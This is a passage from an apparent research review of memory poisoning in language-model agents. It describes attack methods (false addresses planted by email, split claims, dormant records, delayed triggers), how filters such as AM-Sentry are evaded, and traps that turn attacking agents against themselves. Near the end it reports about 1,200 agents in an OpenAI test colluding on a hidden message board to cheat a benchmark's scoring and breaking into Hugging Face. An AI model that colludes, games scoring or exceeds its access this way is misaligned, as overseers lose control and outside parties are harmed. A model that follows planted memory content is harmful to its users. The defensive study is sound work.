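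They call this error reproduction. A rule planted by an attacker could recur the same way, because the records of the agent following it look like the agent's own experience.

Wang and colleagues compared agents that saved task records, agents that saved rules, and agents that saved both. They used three language models on three sets of simulated tasks, and measured success on new tasks after ten rounds of learning. In seven of the nine combinations of model and task set, agents that saved both did worse than agents that saved only records. The largest relative drop was for Llama 4 Scout on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, where adding rules cut success from 20.0% to 7.2%, below the 9.4% scored by an agent with no memory. Saving both helped Gemma 4, the strongest of the three models on this benchmark, on two of the three sets of tasks.

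These scores don't prove that earlier errors produced later ones. The saved rules may instead have been poor from the start, or may have taken up space that useful records would have filled. An association between older and later rules is more direct evidence, but Wang and colleagues describe it only as consistent with error reproduction.

Their alternative, Anti-Persistence, keeps records of past tasks but discards each rule after one use. It had the highest score in seven of the nine combinations. It doesn't break the loop completely, because a record of a mistaken action can still lead the agent to the same rule next time. An attacker's payload inside a task record would also remain in the store.

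An agent's memories can create risks even when none of them is malicious or mistaken. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studies how ordinary information from earlier tasks affects an agent's safety on later, unrelated ones, an effect it calls temporal memory contamination. Researchers measuring an attack's long-term effect therefore need to compare the poisoned agent with one that has done the same work without being attacked. Otherwise they may blame the attacker for a decline in safety that would have happened anyway.

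### Steering an agent and degrading it

An attacker may want an agent to do something specific, such as transfer money, or simply to do its work badly. MemoryDojo mainly measures the first goal, but Yang and colleagues also recorded whether the agent completed its ordinary tasks and could still remember genuine information.

In poisoned runs with a chat history, agents completed between 70.47% and 82.65% of their tasks, depending on the memory system. On average, this was only slightly lower than in runs without a payload. Each run ended with one question about the old conversations. Agents answered these questions less accurately than in unpoisoned runs on A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0, but accuracy did not change significantly on Letta or Memora. The payload may therefore damage recall of genuine history on some systems, although the test used only 31 different questions.

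The agent mostly kept working but occasionally did what the attacker wanted. An attacker would want this pattern, because users have little reason to inspect the memory of an assistant that does its job.

The strongest attacks had mixed effects on ordinary work. In the one-domain runs, replacing the plain payload with the optimised one lowered task success from 69.46% to 53.67% on Letta and from 72.25% to 60.74% on A-MEM, the two systems where later-task reach rose most. The extra actions may have interfered with the user's requests, which would make the attack easier for the user to notice. But on Memora, task success rose from 65.72% to 74.15%, even though the agent also obeyed the attacker more often.

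Degrading an agent calls for a different kind of record. Root, in *Hub-based memory poisoning*, plants conversations in the parts of the embedding space from which users' queries tend to retrieve. The agent then recalls them for a wide range of requests, and they displace the memories it needs, which lowers its overall performance. The attacker needs very little information about the agent and doesn't have to know what anyone will ask. The method resembles the many-subject payloads in *Zombie Agents*, except that the recalled text can do damage just by taking up space. The false preference that made ChatGPT answer everything with a maintenance notice also degraded the agent, but more crudely.

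In MemoryDojo, harmless records crowded the payload out of the search results, whereas in Root's attack, planted records crowd out the useful ones.

### Effects that appear late

A security test can miss a payload that does nothing on the first nine tasks and acts on the tenth. Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina studied 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks on agents with memory. In Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories*, the colleague describes four types: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Agents under attack often behaved normally for much of an interaction. Backdoor and slow-drift attacks in particular could pass tests that examined one step at a time.

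According to the longer version of the article in Stuff, an agent could look more suspicious at one stage and less so at the next before the attack took effect. A tester who saw the behaviour improve might wrongly conclude that the attack had failed, so the researchers recommend judging the whole sequence of interactions. The article gives no success rates for the four types, so it is better support for this way of testing than for any estimate of how common delayed effects are.

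In MemoryDojo's tests of Graphiti with an optimised payload, the agent did what the attacker wanted during the first session in 4 of 93 runs, but on at least one later task in 28 runs. Checking only the first session would have missed most of these later effects. Inspecting the memory store would have been more informative, because Graphiti had saved some form of the payload in all 93 runs.

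## Blocking, detecting and removing poisoned memories

In December 2025, OWASP, the security non-profit, listed memory and context poisoning as a risk to agents. According to *SMSR* (2026), OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications also covers poisoned retrieval stores, under "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses". *ExpGuard* (2026) cites an OWASP project called Agent Memory Guard. The listings give operators a reason to plan for the attack, but they don't show that any defence works.

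An operator can intervene when the agent saves a record, when it recalls one, just before it acts, or after someone discovers the poisoning. Researchers have concentrated on recall, according to *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026). Keeping a bad record out of the store is better when it works, because then nobody has to find and delete it.

### Judging a memory before saving it

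Torres, Shrestha and Misra test an attack and a defence at this stage in *When Agents Remember Too Much*. Their attack, GhostWriter, reaches a personal assistant through an email or a calendar invitation. The attacker guesses what the user will later ask for, finds emails on that topic in a public collection, and rewrites the payload until its embedding is close to the embeddings of those emails. In one example, the attacker sends an email claiming that a colleague's address has changed. When the user later asks the agent to write to that colleague, the message goes to the attacker.

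The researchers ran 16 such scenarios on five memory systems and four models. The agents saved about 98% of the payloads, and the average activation rate, measured after retrieval, was about 60%. The least vulnerable system, ExpeL, stores past action plans instead of facts. Its rates were between 28% and 63%, and the researchers think the model treated these plans as examples rather than established facts.

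Each scenario had a version with commands and a version that politely stated a falsehood. PromptArmor, the injection filter that did best in MPBench, detected 85% of the versions with commands but only 6% of the polite ones. DataFilter detected none of either kind.

Their defence, AM-Sentry, has a language model score each candidate memory, and a fixed rule then decides whether to save it. The middle of its three settings calculates two numbers from scores between 0 and 1:

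usefulness = 0.6 × future utility + 0.4 × trust

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

The agent saves a candidate memory if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. An instruction has a type score of 1.0, and an email from an untrusted sender has an origin score of 0.2. An instruction in such an email therefore has a vulnerability of 1.0 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8, so the agent rejects it.

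A changed email address counts as contact information, which has a type score of only 0.1, so its vulnerability is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 even when it comes from the same stranger. If the model rates the address as essential but gives it the lowest trust score, its usefulness is 0.6 and the agent saves it. The rule therefore stops strangers' commands but can still admit the false fact in the paper's example. In the tests with GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, at least 70% of the polite payloads still got through.

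In the strictest setting, one model applies a seven-item checklist, including whether the memory could change the agent's behaviour, whether it contradicts other memories and whether anyone can verify it. A second model then looks for signs that the email manipulated the first. This setting let through an average of 15% of payloads with the three larger models, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, which struggled with the format.

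AM-Sentry can also screen memories when the agent recalls them, dropping irrelevant items, instructions from untrusted sources and claims that contradict trusted records. With this screen and the strictest setting, the attack succeeded from start to finish in fewer than 12% of tests with the larger models and in about 20% with Llama.

On A-MEM, the stricter settings made the agent slightly less useful, lowering the similarity between its answers and the correct ones by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. But this test covered one simulated working week. A strict filter might reduce usefulness more over several months, when details that seemed useless at first turn out to matter.

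A bigger limitation is that Torres and colleagues tested AM-Sentry only against attackers who didn't know about it. Knowing about a defense can make an attack much more effective. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, found that an adaptive attack on prompts hardened against memory poisoning raised the insertion rate on the model Kimi-K2.6 from 6.2% to 64.6%.

Dash and colleagues recommend starting with a narrower rule on what the agent may save. For example, an operator could let an assistant save a user's preferred meeting times but never a payment address. This would block a false address even if nobody recognised it as false, but the user would have to keep the real addresses elsewhere.

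### Records that do harm only in combination

Even a good filter can fail if it checks records one at a time. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) study this problem in *MemPoison*, a paper unrelated to the May attack of the same name. In one example, the attacker mentions in separate conversations that a company has two deployment environments, that the new one is faster, and that the new one has a certain address. Each statement is plausible on its own, but an agent that recalls all three may send the company's software to that address, which is the attacker's server.

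The benchmark has 1,227 cases of three kinds: a single openly harmful record, a claim split across several records, and a dormant record that matters only for certain requests, such as preparing a monthly financial report. The table shows how often the agent's answer matched the attacker's target, averaged over ten models.

| Defence | Single record | Split claim | Dormant record |
|---|---|---|---|
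| None | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% |
| Consistency check at writing | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% |
| Language model as judge at writing | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% |
| Memory sanitisation | 8.36% | 29.80% | 36.99% |
| Lower ranking for unreliable sources at recall | 43.70% | 17.04% | 71.79% |
| Combined defence | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% |

The consistency check stopped about 89% of the single-record attacks that succeeded without it, 64% of those with dormant records and 56% of those with split claims. With the check in place, dormant-record attacks succeeded most often, even though the check stopped a smaller share of split-claim attacks.

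Lowering the rank of unreliable sources hardly affected single or dormant records but worked well against split claims, probably because the defence only has to push one piece out of the search results. Split claims are already hard to retrieve in full. Under the defences that act at writing, 38.59% of split-claim cases had all their pieces enter the store, but the search didn't return them together. When it did return all the pieces, they caused the harmful answer 83.6% of the time.

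Memory sanitisation worked better here than in the MINJA re-test. With it, the agents still answered 92.98% of unpoisoned tasks correctly, compared with 94.40% without a defence.

The combined defence uses a consistency check, a filter for unusual records and the source ranking. It cut the overall attack success rate from 62.55% to 10.70%, with 93.77% accuracy on unpoisoned tasks. This is strong evidence for combining checks, but every defence was tested against the same attack texts. An attacker who knew about the combination could write texts to get past it.

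### Confirmation and provenance

Users sometimes know whether a statement is true, while a filter can only estimate it. The survey of long-term memory describes PerMIT, a system that prompts the user to confirm an exact value for use with a particular tool. A user who sees the full account number before a payment is more likely to notice a mistake than one who only approves "updated supplier details".

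Confirmation fails if people approve requests without reading them. The delayed attack on Gemini worked because an ordinary word of agreement triggered a memory write. An agent that processes email overnight has nobody to ask, so it would have to wait until morning to use new values.

Provenance labels can work without the user's involvement. The program records where an item came from and limits what the agent may do with it. The label has to follow the information when the agent rewrites it, because a summary of a hostile email really is written by the agent's own model. *MemLineage* points out that nobody can tell such a summary from a harmless one of the same material without knowing its origin. Its system therefore links every memory the agent writes to the records it was derived from, in addition to signing each record.

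SENTINEL, the defence in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, also labels records by source and tracks untrusted input as it spreads. It adds a check for forged reasoning, because the paper's attack plants records that look like the agent's own past reasoning.

A provenance label can correctly identify the source of a false statement. If an attacker takes over a colleague's email account, the label will still name the colleague. AM-Sentry has the same weakness because it gives client emails an origin score of 0.5, so even an instruction from a client's account has a vulnerability of 0.5 and stays below the limit. Treating all outside mail as untrusted would prevent this, but the agent would then ignore real changes to deadlines and contact details.

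### Voting among recalled items

If a poisoned record gets into the store, the agent can still compare it with others, but adding more genuine records to the same context isn't necessarily enough. *MemPoison* reports that the May attack of the same name had a 100% success rate in tests with five planted records, however many records the agent recalled.

RobustRAG, introduced by Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, divides the retrieved texts into small groups and has the model answer from each group separately. A hostile text can then affect only the answer from its own group. One version counts how many answers contain each keyword and asks the model for a final answer based on the common ones. Another combines the groups' probabilities for each next word. No probability can exceed 1, which limits how far one group can shift the total.

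A simple majority vote shows when this works. Suppose the agent recalls five records to find out where to send an invoice, and the model answers from each one separately. A useful record supports the accounts office, a planted one supports the attacker's address, and an irrelevant one gives no answer. (The numbers are invented.)

| Planted | Genuine and useful | Genuine but irrelevant | Votes, attacker to office | Winner |
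|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 to 4 | Office |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 2 to 3 | Office |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 to 2 | Attacker |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 to 1 | Attacker |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 to 0 | Attacker |

The attacker wins whenever planted records outnumber useful genuine ones. If all the genuine records are useful, the attacker needs three of the five records, but if only one is useful, two planted records are enough. An agent often has only one record of a particular preference or address, so a vote may protect the agent less well than it would protect a search engine with many pages on the same subject.

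RobustRAG's advantage is a provable minimum accuracy against a limited number of hostile texts. The proof holds whatever those texts contain, even if the attacker knows the defence, the model and the question. On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, and the proof guaranteed a correct answer for 38%. In experiments, it reduced the success rate of PoisonedRAG and of injected instructions from over 90% to about 10%.

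Xiang and colleagues mainly consider one hostile text among ten retrieved, which is reasonable for web search. But PoisonedRAG's planted texts made up nearly all of the retrieved texts, and AgentPoison is designed to supply every one. No voting method can recover the truth from such a set, so voting must be combined with a defence that limits how many planted records the agent stores or recalls.

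Separating records should also make split claims less effective, because the model no longer reads all the pieces together. But it would prevent the model from combining genuine facts, such as a supplier's name in one record and its address in another.

### Comparison in A-MemGuard

A-MemGuard, which Wei and colleagues published in 2025, looks for attacks by checking for consensus among an agent's related memories. It has the model reason from each memory separately and treats a line of reasoning that disagrees with the others as a sign of attack. It then saves a lesson about the attack in a second store, which the agent consults on later tasks.

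*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard stops over 95% of attacks and reduces throughput by about 15%. These figures need some caution because the survey attributes A-MemGuard to different authors than the other accounts do, and it describes a check before memories are saved, while the others describe one at recall.

Like a vote, the method can fail when enough forged records agree with one another. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* reports that A-MemGuard works against attacks that plant few records, such as MemoryGraft, but fails against the paper's own attack, FARMA. FARMA fills the store with forged records that agree, so the poisoned reasoning becomes the consensus.

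*MemForm* (2026) adapted A-MemGuard to a different kind of agent and had to skip the check whenever the agent had only one record, because there was nothing to compare it with. Torres and colleagues argue that the method also doesn't suit stores of simple facts, because a fact such as a phone number has no chain of reasoning to examine.

### Checking the action

The last chance to prevent harm comes after the agent has chosen an action but before it carries it out. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, designed a check at this point called ShadowMem. A separate small model keeps security notes while the agent works. They cover what the user asked for, which sensitive data the agent has seen and any suspicious instructions. Before each action, the notes are updated as follows:

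new notes = M(old notes, latest step)

decision = J(proposed action, new notes)

M is the memory manager, and J is a judge that approves or blocks the action. Both use the same Qwen3-4B model, which the researchers trained for the two roles. The agent never reads the notes, so an attacker can influence them only indirectly.

Hostile users can request a series of individually harmless actions that together cause harm. ShadowMem reduced the success rate of these attacks from 100% to 8.3%, and the agent still completed 94.4% of harmless tasks. For an attack that injected instructions through web pages and messages over several steps, the success rate fell to 0%.

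The researchers also tested ShadowMem against attackers who knew how it worked. Hostile users succeeded in 12.5% of tests, and in 25.0% when they could read the notes and the judge's reasons and had a strong coding agent rewriting their requests. Injected instructions never succeeded, even when the attacker could read the notes. The percentages are all multiples of one twenty-fourth, so the test set may have had only 24 attacks, in which case 25.0% would mean six successes.

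Wang, Jiang and colleagues explicitly leave memory poisoning out of scope, so these results don't show that ShadowMem stops it. The successful attacks suggest that a false memory could get past ShadowMem. In one, the user explained in advance why deleting a confidential file was harmless, and ShadowMem accepted the explanation because nothing it had seen during the task contradicted it. ShadowMem's notes start empty for each task, so if the agent learned a false preference from an email weeks earlier, the notes would contain no record of that email.

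Carrying the notes over between sessions might help, but they would then be another persistent memory that an attacker could try to poison.

### Deleting the record and its copies

Once an operator knows which records are bad, deleting them can work well. Gao and colleagues removed the known poisoned records from what the agent had recalled and asked the same question again. The answer changed from the attacker's to the correct one in 95.7% of cases when the attack used a single record, 88.9% when it used a split claim and 92.2% when it used a dormant record.

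This experiment is close to a best case because the researchers knew exactly which records to remove and removed every piece of a split claim, whereas an operator may have only one strange answer to start from.

The agent may also have copied the claim, as happened in MemoryDojo's tests. For example, it might follow a false rule about forwarding invoices, then write a monthly summary that describes forwarding as normal practice. Deleting the rule leaves the summary and the task records in place. A search for the rule's original wording may miss the summary, and the agent could learn the rule again from the task records.

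Links between records make the copies easier to trace. The survey of long-term memory describes Zep Agent Skills, which links each part of a saved procedure to records of the tasks that support it. If one of those records is deleted, the system excludes the procedures that depend on it from search until they are repaired. MemLineage's links could help an investigator in a similar way.

Deciding what counts as a copy is difficult. If an agent recalls ten records, one of them poisoned, and then writes a summary, the program can record that the model read all ten but not which ones shaped the summary. Deleting everything written after a poisoned recall is safe but could remove a lot of useful work. MemLineage gives its links different weights, which could help an operator decide what to check first.

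### Expiry and gradual forgetting

Automatic expiry removes records after a set time, even if nobody has noticed the poisoning. But an agent that keeps following the false rule in a poisoned record can keep writing new copies of it, and each copy expires later than the original. Expiry also deletes old facts that are still true, such as an allergy the user mentioned once.

*MemGuard* (2026), a different system from A-MemGuard, removes records that are outdated or contradictory rather than simply old. For each record, it tracks whether the past task succeeded, how often the agent has used the record and which other records conflict with it. It outperformed ReasoningBank, the strongest earlier memory system in the comparison, in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark. On web tasks, the gains were 5.3 to 7.9 percentage points on WebArena and 3.5 to 5.6 on Mind2Web. The benchmarks measure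 ordinary task success, so these results are evidence that regular maintenance can make memory more useful, but not that it removes an attacker's records.

DREAM, the method in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, reduces a suspicious record's influence without deleting it. Each record has a weight w between 0 and 1, and the search multiplies its similarity to the request by that weight:

score = w × cos(q, m)

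In the invoice example from the first section, the planted address had a similarity of 0.97 and displaced the office hours, which had 0.86. If DREAM reduces the planted record's weight to 0.82, its score falls to about 0.80 and the office hours return to the results. Mistakenly lowering a genuine record's weight does less damage than deleting it, because the record can regain its weight.

DREAM looks for suspicious records by adding a little random noise to every embedding and calculating a stability score for each one. Each round, it lowers the weight of records that score far below average, but records that have proved useful in past tasks lose weight more slowly or regain it. On a health-record agent, DREAM cut the success of backdoor attacks by over 95%.

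The stability score has three parts, but the third is calculated directly from the first. If all embeddings have the same length, random noise affects the first part equally on average, whether a record is poisoned or not. The first and third parts would then help little in detecting an attack, and the score may depend largely on feedback about usefulness. A genuine record's weight would then slowly fall if the agent rarely needed it, while a poisoned record could keep its weight if it seemed to produce good results. DREAM also assumes that most records are genuine, so it might not work on a store full of poisoned copies.

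### Restoring an earlier copy

Rollback replaces the whole store with a backup from before the attack. It removes the original poisoned record and all its later copies in that store without anyone having to trace them, but the operator needs to know when the poisoning began.

Suppose a program backs up an agent's memory every night. A hostile email poisons the memory on day 40, and the user notices something wrong on day 100. Restoring the backup from night 39 removes the poison, along with everything genuine the agent learned over 61 days. Restoring the backup from night 60 loses only 40 days but brings back the false record. If the operator can only tell that the poisoning happened between days 20 and 60, the safe choice is the backup from night 19, which loses 81 days.

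The agent's first strange action is a poor guide to when its memory was poisoned, because a planted memory can go unused for weeks until a relevant request comes in. Provenance records that give each memory's source and time of writing let the operator choose a later backup with more confidence. With a log of past sessions, the operator could also add the genuine memories back and leave out those from the hostile source.

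Restoring the memory store doesn't retract messages the agent has already sent or remove the claim from other places the agent saved it, such as a shared document or another agent's memory. The hostile email may still be in the inbox. Unless someone deletes it or blocks the sender, the agent could read it again and save the same false record.

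## Poisoned memory as a defence against attacking agents

Cleaning up a poisoned memory takes a lot of work, and a defender might want to force that work on an attacker. Language-model agents can now carry out much of a cyberattack without human guidance, and as they work they read files, web pages and error messages on the target's machines. The defender controls that text and could plant false content in it for the agent to save and carry into later sessions.

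Since 2024, researchers have shown that defenders can mislead an attacking agent during an attack. There appears to be no published test of whether poisoning an attacking agent's long-term memory affects it in a later session. The case for lasting damage therefore depends on single-session experiments and on the effects of earlier attacks on ordinary agents.

### Mantis

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024), in *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker*, describe Mantis, a program that runs decoy services next to the real ones on a machine. It works as follows:

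1. The attacking agent scans the machine and finds a decoy, such as a file server that lets anyone log in.
2. The agent breaks into the decoy, which confirms that it is hostile.
3. Mantis adds an instruction to the decoy's reply. Formatting codes hide the instruction from a person at a terminal, but the agent reads the raw text.
4. The agent follows the instruction as if it were the next step of the attack.

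The instruction can serve as a counterstrike, in which the agent runs a command that gives the defender control of the attacker's machine. Otherwise it serves as a tarpit, in which the agent searches an endless tree of fake folders with promising names. A person would soon see that the search was pointless, but the agents in the tests never abandoned it.

Pasquini and colleagues tested three agents, running mainly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, against three easy practice machines, because the agents failed on harder ones even without a defence. The agents broke into the undefended machines in about 89% of runs. With the Mantis defence, they succeeded in fewer than 3% of runs, and the counterstrike or tarpit worked in about 95.4%.

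Each run ended after at most 30 rounds, and the researchers measured nothing afterwards. A tarpit counted as a success if the agent was still in it when the run reached that limit. A fresh agent might fall into the same tarpit, but that would be a second one-off injection rather than a lasting effect of the first.

The counterstrike could outlast the run, because the defender's access to the attacker's machine doesn't depend on the agent's memory. The defender could also use that access to edit the agent's notes directly, as Cisco's script edited Claude Code's. The researchers ran only a test command to confirm the connection. They warn that hacking back raises legal and ethical problems, and note that an attacker can limit the damage by running the agent in a sandbox, isolated from the rest of the machine.

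### False leads in the agent's own notes

*Cloak, Honey, Trap* (Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, 2025) relies more on false information than on commands and comes closest to memory poisoning. Some attacking agents, such as PentestGPT, have a model summarise the output of each tool and update a written record of open ports, passwords and possible next steps. The record carries information from one step to the next within a session, much as persistent memory carries it between sessions.

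The defender plants false software versions, invented vulnerabilities or a log entry that lists every known flaw as fixed. The attacking agent copies these into its record and considers them at every later step, even if it found them somewhere odd, such as a comment in a web page.

For these techniques, the researchers counted a success when false content entered the record, so this part of their success rate measures only insertion within one run. Across all techniques they tested this way, on three agents and 4,233 altered texts, the success rate averaged 55% to 68%, depending on the model. Adding an explicit prompt injection usually lowered the rate, because the model or its provider's safeguards recognised the manipulation. Plausible falsehoods have the same advantage over commands in attacks on ordinary agents.

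Ayzenshteyn and colleagues then ran PentestGPT with GPT-4o against 11 practice machines, three times on each with ten planted items and three times without. The agent never got into a protected machine, so the paper reports a 100% success rate for the defence. But the agent also never got into four of the machines when they were unprotected, so the defence can only have made a difference on the other seven.

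Filling the record with clutter also harmed the agent. The researchers kept one obviously valuable task on PentestGPT's list and added irrelevant ones. After about 60 additions, or 10,000 tokens, the agent's accuracy in choosing the right task fell from 100% to about 20%. In another test, they lured the agent into listing more than 2,000 files, and every later step took 60 times as long because the list stayed in the agent's history.

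An attacker who reused the record in the next session would carry the clutter over too, but the experiments didn't test this. The researchers expected attackers to reset an agent that stopped working, so they suggest instructions that make it perform slightly worse instead. This gives the attacker less reason to reset the agent and makes the fault harder to find.

### Newer agents and newer decoys

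Both studies used models from 2024, and fixed traps have since become less effective. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six kinds of trap on six more recent models. On average, the planted content affected the agent's behaviour in fewer than a fifth of the first 20 steps. Agents noticed inconsistencies and went back to the real target.

Their own system, AgentSnare, invents fake files and services as the agent looks for them and keeps them consistent with what it has already shown. They tested it against four attacking models on 15 vulnerable web applications, for a total of 60 combinations. No agent exploited a real target within three attempts. The decoys took up 49.9% of the agents' tool calls, and 89.5% of the agents' claims to have finished the job depended on fake evidence.

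The false claims of success are the most relevant result for memory. An agent that wrongly concludes it has succeeded may save a record of the method and later imitate it, as agents do with the false successes in MemoryGraft. But AgentSnare only takes measurements within a single attack, so its results don't show whether this happens.

Wang, Yu and Sun (2026), in *AgentTrap*, got weaker results against eight widely used agents. They let the agents attack a website with one real flaw and one decoy. The decoy's replies changed with the agent's behaviour and were meant to eventually lead the agent to hand over its own API key. Attacks on the real flaw succeeded in 46 of 48 runs without a defence and in 38 of 48 with AgentTrap. The decoy captured a key in nine runs, all with two agents running on DeepSeek models.

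In 18 runs with Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, AgentTrap captured no keys, mainly because the models recognised the request as an attempt to steal a credential. One other agent, Strix, was safe by design because its tools ran in a sandbox without access to the key. With only three runs for each combination of agent and model, small differences between agents are unreliable.

*Optional Traps* (2026) notes that few studies compare a system that uses deception with one that has the same security improvements but no deception, so part of the reported benefit of deception may come from removing a real weakness. This problem matters less for Mantis, which left the real vulnerability in place.

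Some effects of these defences could outlast an attack. The last column lists possibilities, not test results.

| Defence | Effect during the attack | What might remain afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Mantis, counterstrike | The agent gives the defender control of the attacker's machine | Access, until the attacker rebuilds the machine |
| Mantis, tarpit | The agent searches fake folders | Notes about the folders, if the agent saves them |
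| Cloak, Honey, Trap | False leads enter the agent's record | The record, if a later session reuses it |
| AgentSnare | The agent claims success against a decoy | A false record of success, if the agent saves it |
| AgentTrap | The agent hands over the attacker's API key | The key, until the attacker replaces it |

### Five conditions for lasting damage

To impair an attacking agent through its memory, the defender needs five things to go right, and the attacker can interfere with each.

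This defence works only if the attacking agent saves what it reads. Dash and colleagues found that agents that save less are harder to poison, so an attacker can limit what the agent saves or wipe its notes after each session. The agent then has to explore the target again. On the easy machines in the Mantis tests, a successful attack took about 5.6 actions on average, so wiping the notes would lose almost no progress. In a large network that an attacker has explored for weeks, it could lose most of the progress.

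A later session must then recall the false content. A planted claim about one company's server is useless to the defender if the attacker never returns to that company. Even on ordinary agents, Yang and colleagues found that a poisoned observation usually lost influence over later sessions, although *When Malicious Instructions Persist* found that a poisoned rule could still work after several harmless interactions. The attacker can easily restart the agent, but this helps only if the agent doesn't reload the same notes. The attacker can also keep separate notes for each target, which prevents false content from spreading but also stops the agent from using what it learned on one network to attack another.

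Next, the agent must act on the content. *AgentCanary* (2026) reports that many agents appear to trust recalled memory without rechecking it. An attacker can warn the agent about traps, but an agent that is too suspicious gets little done. When Ayzenshteyn and colleagues put such a warning in the system prompt of PentestGPT with GPT-4o, the share of traps that worked fell from 83.92% to 1.04%, but the agent also treated 94.12% of genuine information as a trap.

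A combination of several detection methods gave a better balance. It let 14.19% of traps work and wrongly rejected 25.07% of genuine information. But an agent that explores a defended network meets many traps, and if each has an independent chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten does is:

1 − (1 − 0.1419)^10 = 78%

An agent that recognises one trap may well recognise similar ones, so the real figure could be lower. Suspicion may also hinder newer agents less. According to *Say Shibboleth* (2026), an attacking agent called Rouxii correctly identified open-source honeypots, or decoy systems, in 97% of cases when its prompt listed clues to look for, and in 19% without them. Recognising a well-known honeypot is probably easier than recognising one false line in a genuine log.

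The fourth condition is that the attacker has no clean copy of the memory. An attacker with backups can restore one, losing the agent's recent notes. The attacker can also run several agents and compare their notes, but this multiplies the computation required and doesn't help if all the agents have read the same false file.

*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) proposes a lower-overhead kind of clean copy for ordinary agents, a separate log of completed safety steps that only the agent's own trusted code can write. The log adds only microseconds. An attacker could adapt it to record which scans the agent actually ran, but it couldn't show whether the server's answers were true.

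Finally, the agent must not check whether the content is true. An agent that reads a false password in a note will probably discover the mistake when it first tries to log in, but one that reads that a server has no vulnerabilities has no reason to look for any, so the mistake can last. False reassurance therefore seems more promising than false leads for a defender who wants a lasting effect, though false leads waste more of the agent's time at first.

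An attacker can counter this by periodically retesting servers that the notes describe as safe. Each test takes time and makes the attack easier to detect, and a login with a planted password can raise an alarm. *LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) treats a similar choice as a budget problem in which the agent must either continue with a suspected decoy or skip it. Skipping saves effort but may lose a real target.

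A human attacker can also step in, read the notes and delete what looks wrong. Pasquini and colleagues and Ayzenshteyn and colleagues both regard this as a partial success for the defence, because needing a human removes much of the speed and scale that make autonomous attacks attractive. Suspicion alone can also slow people down. *Rouxii* (2026) describes a study of 130 professional security testers in which those who knew that deception might be present made less progress and spent more effort, even when they couldn't reliably identify the decoys.

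The attacker can break several of these conditions with little effort. Poisoning seems most likely to do lasting damage when the attacking agent returns to the same network for weeks, keeps detailed notes and has little human supervision. A trap that works immediately would be more useful than a poisoned memory against an agent that attacks once and moves on.

### Poisoned peer lists in botnets

False data can mislead scripted malware even though it doesn't understand false statements in a log. If the malware reads addresses or settings from outside, it will use any values it accepts as valid. Peer-to-peer botnets are the best example. A botnet is a network of infected computers, or bots, that a criminal controls. In a peer-to-peer botnet, each bot keeps a list of other bots' addresses and updates it by requesting addresses from them.

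This design has no central server for the police to seize, but *SoK: P2PWNED* (Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues, 2013) points out that it exposes botnets to other attacks, including poisoning. A defender can pose as a bot and offer addresses of computers the defender controls. If these replace enough of the genuine entries, the bots lose contact with each other and with the criminal.

Investigators and security companies poisoned the peer lists of GameOver Zeus, a botnet that stole banking details, so that infected computers contacted the defenders' servers. They also had to take control of a backup channel, a set of web addresses that the malware generated automatically. The US Department of Justice announced the operation in June 2014. In July 2014, researchers found a new version of the malware that no longer used the peer-to-peer network.

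Like the GameOver Zeus bots, attacking agents save information from sources that a defender may control, which leaves them open to poisoning. But poisoning an agent's notes achieves little if the attacker has another copy, just as poisoning the peer lists alone might not have cut off GameOver Zeus, which had a backup channel. Even a successful operation may last only until the attacker builds something new.

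Most of the differences make poisoning more effective against botnets than against attacking agents. All copies of a bot follow the same rules, so once researchers know which peer-list entries the program accepts, they can poison thousands of bots in the same way. Agents may use different models and memory systems, and even the same agent may save a claim one time and ignore it the next. A bot also needs its peer list to receive commands, whereas an agent with bad notes can explore the network again.

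An agent's memory has the weakness that one false belief about a network can influence many of the agent's decisions, whereas a false address in a bot's peer list only affects which computers the bot contacts.

### The shared board in the Hugging Face attack

Attacking agents may also come to rely on a shared store. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened. Two staff members at METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked on the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

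According to Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat. Within four hours, they developed a cheat that worked throughout ExploitGym, then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. This effort led to the attack on Hugging Face, which 700 agents joined. By METR's count, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

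The board shows that many agents can rely on information that others have stored. It also suggests that a defender could poison a shared board more efficiently than 1,200 separate memories, since one false post about how the scoring program worked could have reached hundreds of agents. MINJA exploits the same reliance on others' information in a store that many users share.

But the investigation didn't test poisoning. It doesn't show how the agents would have treated a false post, or how well they would have worked without the board. Sharing could also have helped them correct mistakes with much less checking by each agent. If one agent tested a false claim and posted the result, the others wouldn't have had to test it. A defender who could write to such a board might also be able to shut it down, which would be simpler and have a more predictable effect.

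### Harm to legitimate agents

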